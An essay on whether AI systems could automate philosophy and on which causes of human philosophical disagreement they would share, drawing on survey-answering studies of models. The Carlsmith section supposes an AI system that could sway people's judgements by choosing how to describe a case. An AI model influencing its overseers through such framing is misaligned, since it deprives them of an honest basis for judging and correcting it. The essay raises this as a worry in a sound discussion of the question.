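The ladder works only if good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. This is plausible up to a point, since many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can see that they are very good. But recognising the best answer isn't always easier than finding it. In chess, someone who wants to be sure that a move is best has to consider the alternatives, much as if they were choosing the move themselves. Bentham's Bulldog admits that recognising good philosophy might stop being easier than producing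 it at some level of ability, though he would be surprised if this happened abruptly.

Mistakes could also accumulate if each model graded the next. If a model like Claude Opus 4 graded the critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument, the next model would learn to write the mistaken one. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's good standards and never recovers the rest. The tenth generation after the human graders would then keep about 60 per cent of the humans' good standards (0.95¹⁰). In mathematics, developers could test every generation with a proof checker and correct any decline, but in philosophy they would have to rely on the graders.

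*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found that models' grades for student essays in higher education agreed with human grades no better than chance (between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the models agreed moderately with one another on the overall grade. This is only indirect evidence about philosophy, but a series of such graders might look reliable because each generation agreed with the last, even after their grades had stopped matching human judgement.

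Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires. They also discussed the risk that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird and so lock in something mediocre. Human graders who rejected such conclusions would limit what the first generation could learn. But graders can't accept every strange conclusion either, since most are probably wrong.

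### Choosing methods by their record

Bentham's Bulldog says that a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, meaning general rules for forming beliefs. One system might give more weight to intuitions, and another to simple theories. They would then compare the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to the most successful.

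Under the plan, Shulman would decide how much weight to give qualities such as simplicity and common sense by looking at the results of different weights. Rescher's theory had no such neutral way to decide.

But a test can select only the rules that affect its outcome. Two systems might forecast the weather equally well, although one relies on moral intuitions about particular cases and the other ignores them. Their forecasts would give us no reason to prefer either as a moral philosopher. Training on checkable questions could also favor rules that are wrong for philosophy. Physicists have often done well by abandoning common sense, so the plan might select a system that gives common sense little weight. Philosophers disagree about whether it deserves so little weight in ethics.

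Bentham's Bulldog accepts that methods may not transfer, and that someone who starts with the wrong moral intuitions may never reason their way to the right view. He hopes very capable systems would at least avoid common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. He puts the odds at perhaps 60 per cent that we could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

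Dai is more doubtful. He argues that we understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two don't look very similar. It would therefore be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

The opposite view draws support from Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, who thinks philosophy is a science that needs no special method. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, concludes from this that AI systems able to automate the natural and formal sciences could also automate philosophy. Many copies of a system could work on small problems at the same time. The post's author considers this view worth hearing but thinks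 Dai is more likely to be right.

Dai replied that mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simpler explanations of the data. These formal accounts are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing close to them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand its nature so much less well.

This is a fair challenge to Williamson, but developers do not need a formal theory of a subject to train a model in it. They train models to program, for example, by running the programs the models write. The lack of a way to check philosophical conclusions is therefore a more direct obstacle than the lack of a theory. It would remain even if Williamson were right about method, because a philosopher could reason exactly as a mathematician does and still have no proof checker to test the conclusions.

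The skills a model learns from checkable problems may not improve its philosophy. Cooper and colleagues provide some early evidence. They compared ten pairs of models, where one model in each pair used extended reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and programming, and the other did not. The reasoning model judged critiques better in six pairs, worse in three, and equally well in one. No difference was larger than 0.015, which is less than the margin of error on any single score. Their best guess is that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions.

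The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because in six of the ten pairs the researchers only switched extended reasoning on or off in the same model. Any lasting benefit of the training would have helped both versions. The other four pairs compared separately trained models, and the reasoning model did slightly better in three of them. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, had the best score overall.

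## Which causes of human disagreement would AI systems share?

Even with a good training signal, an AI system might face some of the obstacles that keep human philosophers from agreeing, depending on where each obstacle comes from. If an obstacle comes from the questions themselves, it would affect any reasoner who asked them. If it comes from human minds, it would affect an AI system only if the system resembled us in the relevant way. If it comes from human institutions, it would affect the system only if something similar shaped its training.

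| Cause of disagreement | Where it mainly lies | Would AI systems share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Premises that opponents can deny | Questions | Yes |
| No agreed check on answers, and so poor feedback | Questions | Yes, unless someone finds a check |
| Plausible claims that conflict | Questions | Yes |
| No objective answer, where anti-realism is true | Questions | Yes |
| Different weights for simplicity, common sense and so on | Minds | Depends on their training |
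| Limits on what we can understand | Minds | Uncertain |
| Careers and reputations | Institutions | No, but training for approval may replace them |

The table omits the explanation that solved questions leave philosophy, because their departure affects how successful philosophy looks but does not cause disagreement.

### What any reasoner would face

Newcomb's problem shows that extra computing power might do little to resolve disagreement. Someone who predicts people's choices very reliably offers you two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Those who favor taking both accept this, but point out that the money is already in place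 when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

In a discussion of Newcomb's problem under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, one participant could not understand how anyone could admit that one-boxers end up richer and still defend taking both boxes. Another replied that this outcome is stipulated in the problem, so anyone surprised that two-boxers admit it has probably misunderstood their view. The two sides disagree about whether the rational choice is the one whose takers tend to do best. An AI system could not settle this by simulating the game a billion times, because both sides would accept the results. If developers rewarded a model for its winnings, it would become a one-boxer, but two-boxers would say the developers had only trained it to be the kind of chooser that such predictors reward.

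A more capable system would also identify more of the consequences of rejecting a premise. But when faced with a valid argument, it could still choose which claim to give up, as human physicalists can with the zombie argument.

A large amount of data also doesn't help if people disagree about what the data show. Engineers can record every calculation a language model performs, which nobody can do for a brain. But researchers still disagree about whether these models understand language or only match patterns. *The Philosophy of Language Models* traces these disputes to much older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

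AI systems do have one advantage in getting feedback. Developers can present the trolley cases to fresh copies of a model in either order and see whether the order changes the answers, which nobody can do with a single person. If it does, they learn that the model is inconsistent, but not which of its judgements is right.

### Approval in place of reputation

A language model has no job to lose and no earlier articles to defend, so the career pressures on philosophers do not apply to it. But the companies that train models have commercial interests. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that these companies have strong incentives to train models to deny being conscious, whatever the truth is. If a company rewards such denials, they are not evidence that the model lacks experiences. Some companies may not have this incentive, since one that sells artificial companions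 might profit from a model that seems to have feelings. If a company trained its model to claim feelings, those claims would not be evidence either.

Similar pressures may affect other subjects. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes research suggesting that models tend to adopt the ideologies of the companies and countries that build them.

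A philosopher can build a career by disagreeing with colleagues, whereas training for approval would push AI models with similar graders towards the same views. Models whose makers had opposed interests could come to disagree more, for reasons as unrelated to the truth as a philosopher's wish to protect a reputation.

### Greater ability and inherited concepts

If philosophical questions are too hard for us, as van Inwagen suspects, a sufficiently intelligent AI system could escape the problem. If McGinn is right, the system would have to think differently from us, not just faster.

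Bentham's Bulldog argues that ability should help. He says we know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with all its apparent history in place. He expects AI systems to have more of this knowledge than we do, because we acquired ours as a by-product of evolved intelligence, whereas developers will aim much more directly at clear thinking.

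One could object that we know some of these things only because they are facts about us. Moral truths, for instance, might be truths about what we would value after ideal reflection. He rightly answers that our attitudes do not determine whether God exists, or whether one moment in time is objectively present. His most convincing examples, however, are claims that hardly anyone disputes. They show that people can know what they cannot verify, but not that more of the same ability would settle questions that divide the ablest people. He also concedes that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, in which case a system with mistaken starting points would remain mistaken.

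Those starting points would come largely from us. McGinn imagines creatures who cannot conceive of empty space inside a solid object. Suppose they trained a language model on everything they had ever written. The model would learn their words for gaps and for solid objects, but also that nobody seriously says that solid objects contain gaps. If it learned only to predict their writing, it would give that statement a very low probability. If the creatures then rewarded it for explanations they found convincing, it would become even less likely to produce the right one.

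The model might do better if its makers rewarded it for predicting how far various objects can be squeezed. An internal representation of hidden gaps would improve its predictions, so training could produce one even if no text contained the idea. Human physicists have also gone beyond everyday concepts in response to experiments. For consciousness, however, nobody knows which predictions a better concept would improve. An AI system could therefore be capable of forming the concepts we lack, but its training might still have limited it to ours.

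### Do some answers require conscious experience?

AI systems might also lack something that human philosophers have. The argument is:

1. Some philosophical truths can be known only by someone who has had conscious experiences.
2. AI systems have no conscious experiences.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot know these truths.

The nature of consciousness is the obvious example. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a system that had never felt pleasure or pain might be unable to see that pleasure is desirable and pain is not. He takes the worry seriously but offers two replies.

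His first reply is that models trained on human writing will pick up many human intuitions. Current models already give the answer that pointless, intense pain is bad. This reply is reasonable for judgements that people share. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, because sighted people agree about it. But on the disputed questions, people who have had the relevant experiences contradict one another. Everyone who argues about whether pain is physical has felt pain. A model that relied on their testimony would have conflicting evidence and no experience of its own to compare it with.

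The other reply accepts the first premise but denies that the second is a permanent obstacle. If we need consciousness to answer hard philosophical questions, he says, we should build conscious AI systems to work on them. He claims that even people who think consciousness depends on what a mind is made of normally allow that the right kind of digital mind could be conscious. That is doubtful, since someone who thinks only living cells can produce experience would not allow it. Developers would also need to know which systems are conscious, and finding out would require an answer to part of the mind–body problem. Asking the systems would not settle the matter if training had determined their answers.

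A participant in the discussion of Williamson went further, arguing that we cannot formalise philosophy until we understand thinking, and cannot understand thinking until we understand consciousness. Another objected that we could make philosophical progress without doing the thinking ourselves, by reading the internet of some advanced aliens. The first replied that the aliens would then have done the thinking. In much the same way, when a language model repeats what it has learned from human philosophers, humans have done the thinking.

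Even if the argument is sound, it gives a reason why AI systems might do worse than human philosophers but doesn't explain why humans disagree. One proposed cause of human disagreement might even disappear without consciousness. Nagel argues that free will is puzzling because we cannot give up either the view from inside our own lives or the view from outside. A system with no inner life would have only the outside view, although it would have read many descriptions of the inside view.

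### How models answer philosophers' survey questions

Researchers have begun to test how models answer the questions in the PhilPapers surveys. *What does AI believe in?*, an early example, put the thirty questions of the first survey to four OpenAI models. The strongest model's answers correlated with philosophers' average views.

In a newer test, described in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave a variety of models the 2020 survey. Most of the models often agreed with one another even where philosophers tend to disagree. This surprised him, because companies market some of them, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different. The models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and their answers tended to fit the views of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

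*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) reports the same slant. In May 2026, its author asked ten models where they would donate money and which jobs are morally best. The models typically gave evasive answers about jobs until the author added that people disagree but that the model should pick an answer. Their replies then resembled the career advice of effective altruists.

We know less about whether rewording a question would change the position itself. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a blog post from January 2025, asked five models how they would answer if they had opinions, but it used a single prompt, so it cannot show whether the answers are stable. Freeborn warns that models often play a role suggested by the prompt and may change their answers under pressure in a conversation, so he hesitates to call those answers beliefs. This would not completely distinguish models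 from philosophers, whose judgements about the trolley cases also depended on how the cases were presented.

Other researchers ask models to answer as particular people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, which listed details such as their specialities and where they had studied. They then had seven models answer a hundred survey questions as each philosopher would. They coded every answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured the variance of the answers to each question. The variance is 0.25 if half the people accept a view and half reject it, and zero if everyone gives the same answer.

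| Source of the answers | Average variance per question |
|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after further training on the 2009 survey | 0.028 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 |

The models also exaggerated the differences between specialists and everyone else. In the full 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The average gap was 69 points in the models' answers. Training one model on philosophers' real answers from 2009 made the relationships between its answers to different questions more realistic, but the model then gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 of the questions.

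Part of this uniformity comes from the task. Suppose a model knows nothing relevant about a hundred philosophers except that 57 per cent of philosophers are physicalists. Its best guess about each of them is "physicalist", so its hundred guesses show no disagreement. Shi and Haupt also used a setting that makes models give their most probable answer, which removes random variation. The philosophers had answered only 19 per cent of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The experiment mainly shows how researchers could mistake a model's best guesses for a consensus. It does not show what the models would conclude if they answered as themselves.

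*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reported a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model. The model played 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated thirty statements about whether physics describes reality on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average ratings differed from the human averages by only 8 or 9 points. But people's ratings were often spread evenly over the scale or bunched near one end, while the model's formed a narrower hump. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found the same narrowing outside philosophy. On questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their moral and social attitudes, simulated respondents' answers had on average only about 24 per cent of the spread of people's answers.

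There is some contrary evidence. According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* had 25 models answer the World Values Survey as themselves. Most of them favoured self-expression over a concern with basic needs, but Tunguz was surprised by how far apart they were. Models may agree more on philosophers' questions than on questions about values in general, or the result may depend on how one measures the distance between their answers.

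Philosophical premises are as deniable for a model as for a person, and the model has no better way to check them. But models that learn from much the same texts may start with similar views, and so agree even though these obstacles remain. If models do agree where philosophers don't, this fits the idea that the obstacles only prolong disagreement between people who start with different views.

### How much ten models' agreement is worth

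Agreement among such models would be weak evidence for what they agreed on. Suppose *n* thermometers are equally accurate, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one thermometer's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 means that the errors always rise and fall together. The average of the readings is as accurate as the average from this number of independent thermometers:

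*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from setting two variances equal and solving for *m*. If a single reading has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent readings has variance *v* ÷ *m*, and the average of *n* readings with correlated errors has variance (*v* ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation between errors | Ten sources are worth | Any number of sources is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
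| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between models' errors is 0.8, ten models carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would add hardly anything. The formula is meant for numerical measurements, such as thermometer readings, so it applies only roughly to philosophical answers. The 0.8 is also an assumption, because we would need to know the right answers to measure how far models' errors in philosophy are correlated. We can observe that their answers match, but they would match whether the models shared a mistake or had all found the truth.

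Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting models on the subjects where they converge. He adds that similar answers from very different approaches would be evidence of truth. That is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on how different the approaches are. Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, and their graders may have similar tastes.

Models from different companies do differ, however. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had groups of models propose ideas together. In groups where some members had more authority than others, using models from three companies instead of one increased the diversity of ideas by 34 per cent in one set-up and 15 per cent in another. In groups of equals, the same change reduced diversity by 4 per cent. Different models can therefore contribute different ideas, at least under some conditions, but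 they might still make the same mistakes when judging those ideas.

A better test would change the models' training text. *The AIs seem like EAs* asks what models would have said about charity if they had been trained on text from twenty years ago, when the best guides to giving were organisations like Charity Navigator. If they would have given different advice, their present agreement reflects what people happened to be writing recently. Agreement about free will would be more impressive if it came from models trained separately on texts from traditions that had little contact with one another.

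Human philosophers share teachers and textbooks too, so their errors are also correlated, and widespread use of models could make this worse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that people who get their information from models may encounter fewer points of view. It also rightly notes that a narrower range of answers is not bad in itself, because models' answers will vary less as they become more accurate. In philosophy, we have no independent way to tell whether the range has narrowed because models became more accurate or for some other reason.

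### Philosophy as extending our concepts

In a January 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote for himself, says that part of what philosophers do is work out how our concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. We learn to use the word "knowledge" in ordinary situations, which do not settle what to say about Smith and the ten coins in his pocket. Philosophers compare judgements about such cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together, which they call *reflective equilibrium*. Carlsmith compares the problem of unfamiliar cases with a well-known difficulty in machine learning. When a model receives an input unlike any of its training examples, those examples do not fully determine how it should respond.

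People who start from the same moral practices might refine and extend them in different ways, and in some cases perhaps none of these is the one objectively correct way. He gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We might still want AI systems to extend our concepts as we would, simply because it is our way. This is why he writes of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy. Teaching it to a machine might be more like bringing someone up in a particular culture than like teaching mathematics.

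He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to predict how humans would extend a concept, but he worries more about whether they would be disposed to extend it the same way. A system might have a concept, which he calls "schmonesty", that matches our concept of honesty in everyday cases and diverges from it in strange ones. People could not always correct this by giving their own opinion. Suppose a system is trying to determine whether some way of influencing people is manipulative, and can predict that we will say yes if it describes the case one way and no if it describes it another way. Its choice of description would then itself influence us, perhaps manipulatively.

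If Carlsmith is right, some philosophical disagreement comes from contingent features of human minds, which an AI system might not share. But a system without them would not necessarily be nearer the truth. It might agree with its copies and disagree with us, with no fact to settle who was right. His view best fits questions about knowledge, honesty and personal identity. Whether there is a god, or whether a fish feels pain, does not seem to depend on how we would choose to extend a concept. Carlsmith does not claim that it does, and he accepts that philosophers do many things besides extending concepts.

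In a comment on the essay, Dai objected that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. He thinks developers would have to impose one philosophical tradition on everybody, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find a compromise, and that none of these would be acceptable. His first point assumes that the traditions are competing for a single correct answer, which Carlsmith leaves open, but the second applies either way. Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different sorts of philosophy even after reflection, so "human-like" does not pick out one way of reasoning. Another commenter warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of "human-like", because some philosophers reject that method.

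### If philosophy is an ordinary science

Williamson would reject the idea that philosophers mainly study concepts. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explains that, on his view, a philosopher who investigates knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds rather than the word "bird" or our concept of one. On this view, philosophers aim at truths about their subject as other scientists do, so an AI system would not need a distinctively human way of extending concepts.

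His view also implies that no cause of disagreement is unique to philosophical questions. If philosophers use much the same methods as other researchers, their slower convergence must come from differences of degree or from the way people do the work. Some of these causes might not affect AI systems. Ross's forty philosophers each insist on working through all forty parts of a question. Copies of an AI system could rely on one another's results instead, though they would then also pass on one another's mistakes.

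According to the post, Williamson usually takes some alleged difference between philosophy and science and argues that it misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes science or is minor. Several participants in the discussion proposed differences that they thought would withstand these objections. One said that philosophers have to keep debating their definitions, while scientists settle theirs and move on, since geometers would not get far if they kept debating what points and lines are. Another doubted that parthood, the relation between a part and a whole, is as separate from our concept of it as birds are from our concept of birds.

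A third participant agreed with Williamson that philosophy should be able to advance like any other science, but thought philosophers could get stuck in wrong answers unusually easily, because contradictions are harder to notice than in mathematics and because "reality doesn't push back" when a hypothetical case is difficult to test. Williamson could accept this and still deny that philosophy is exceptional, since physicists also have no agreed way to check their interpretations of quantum mechanics.
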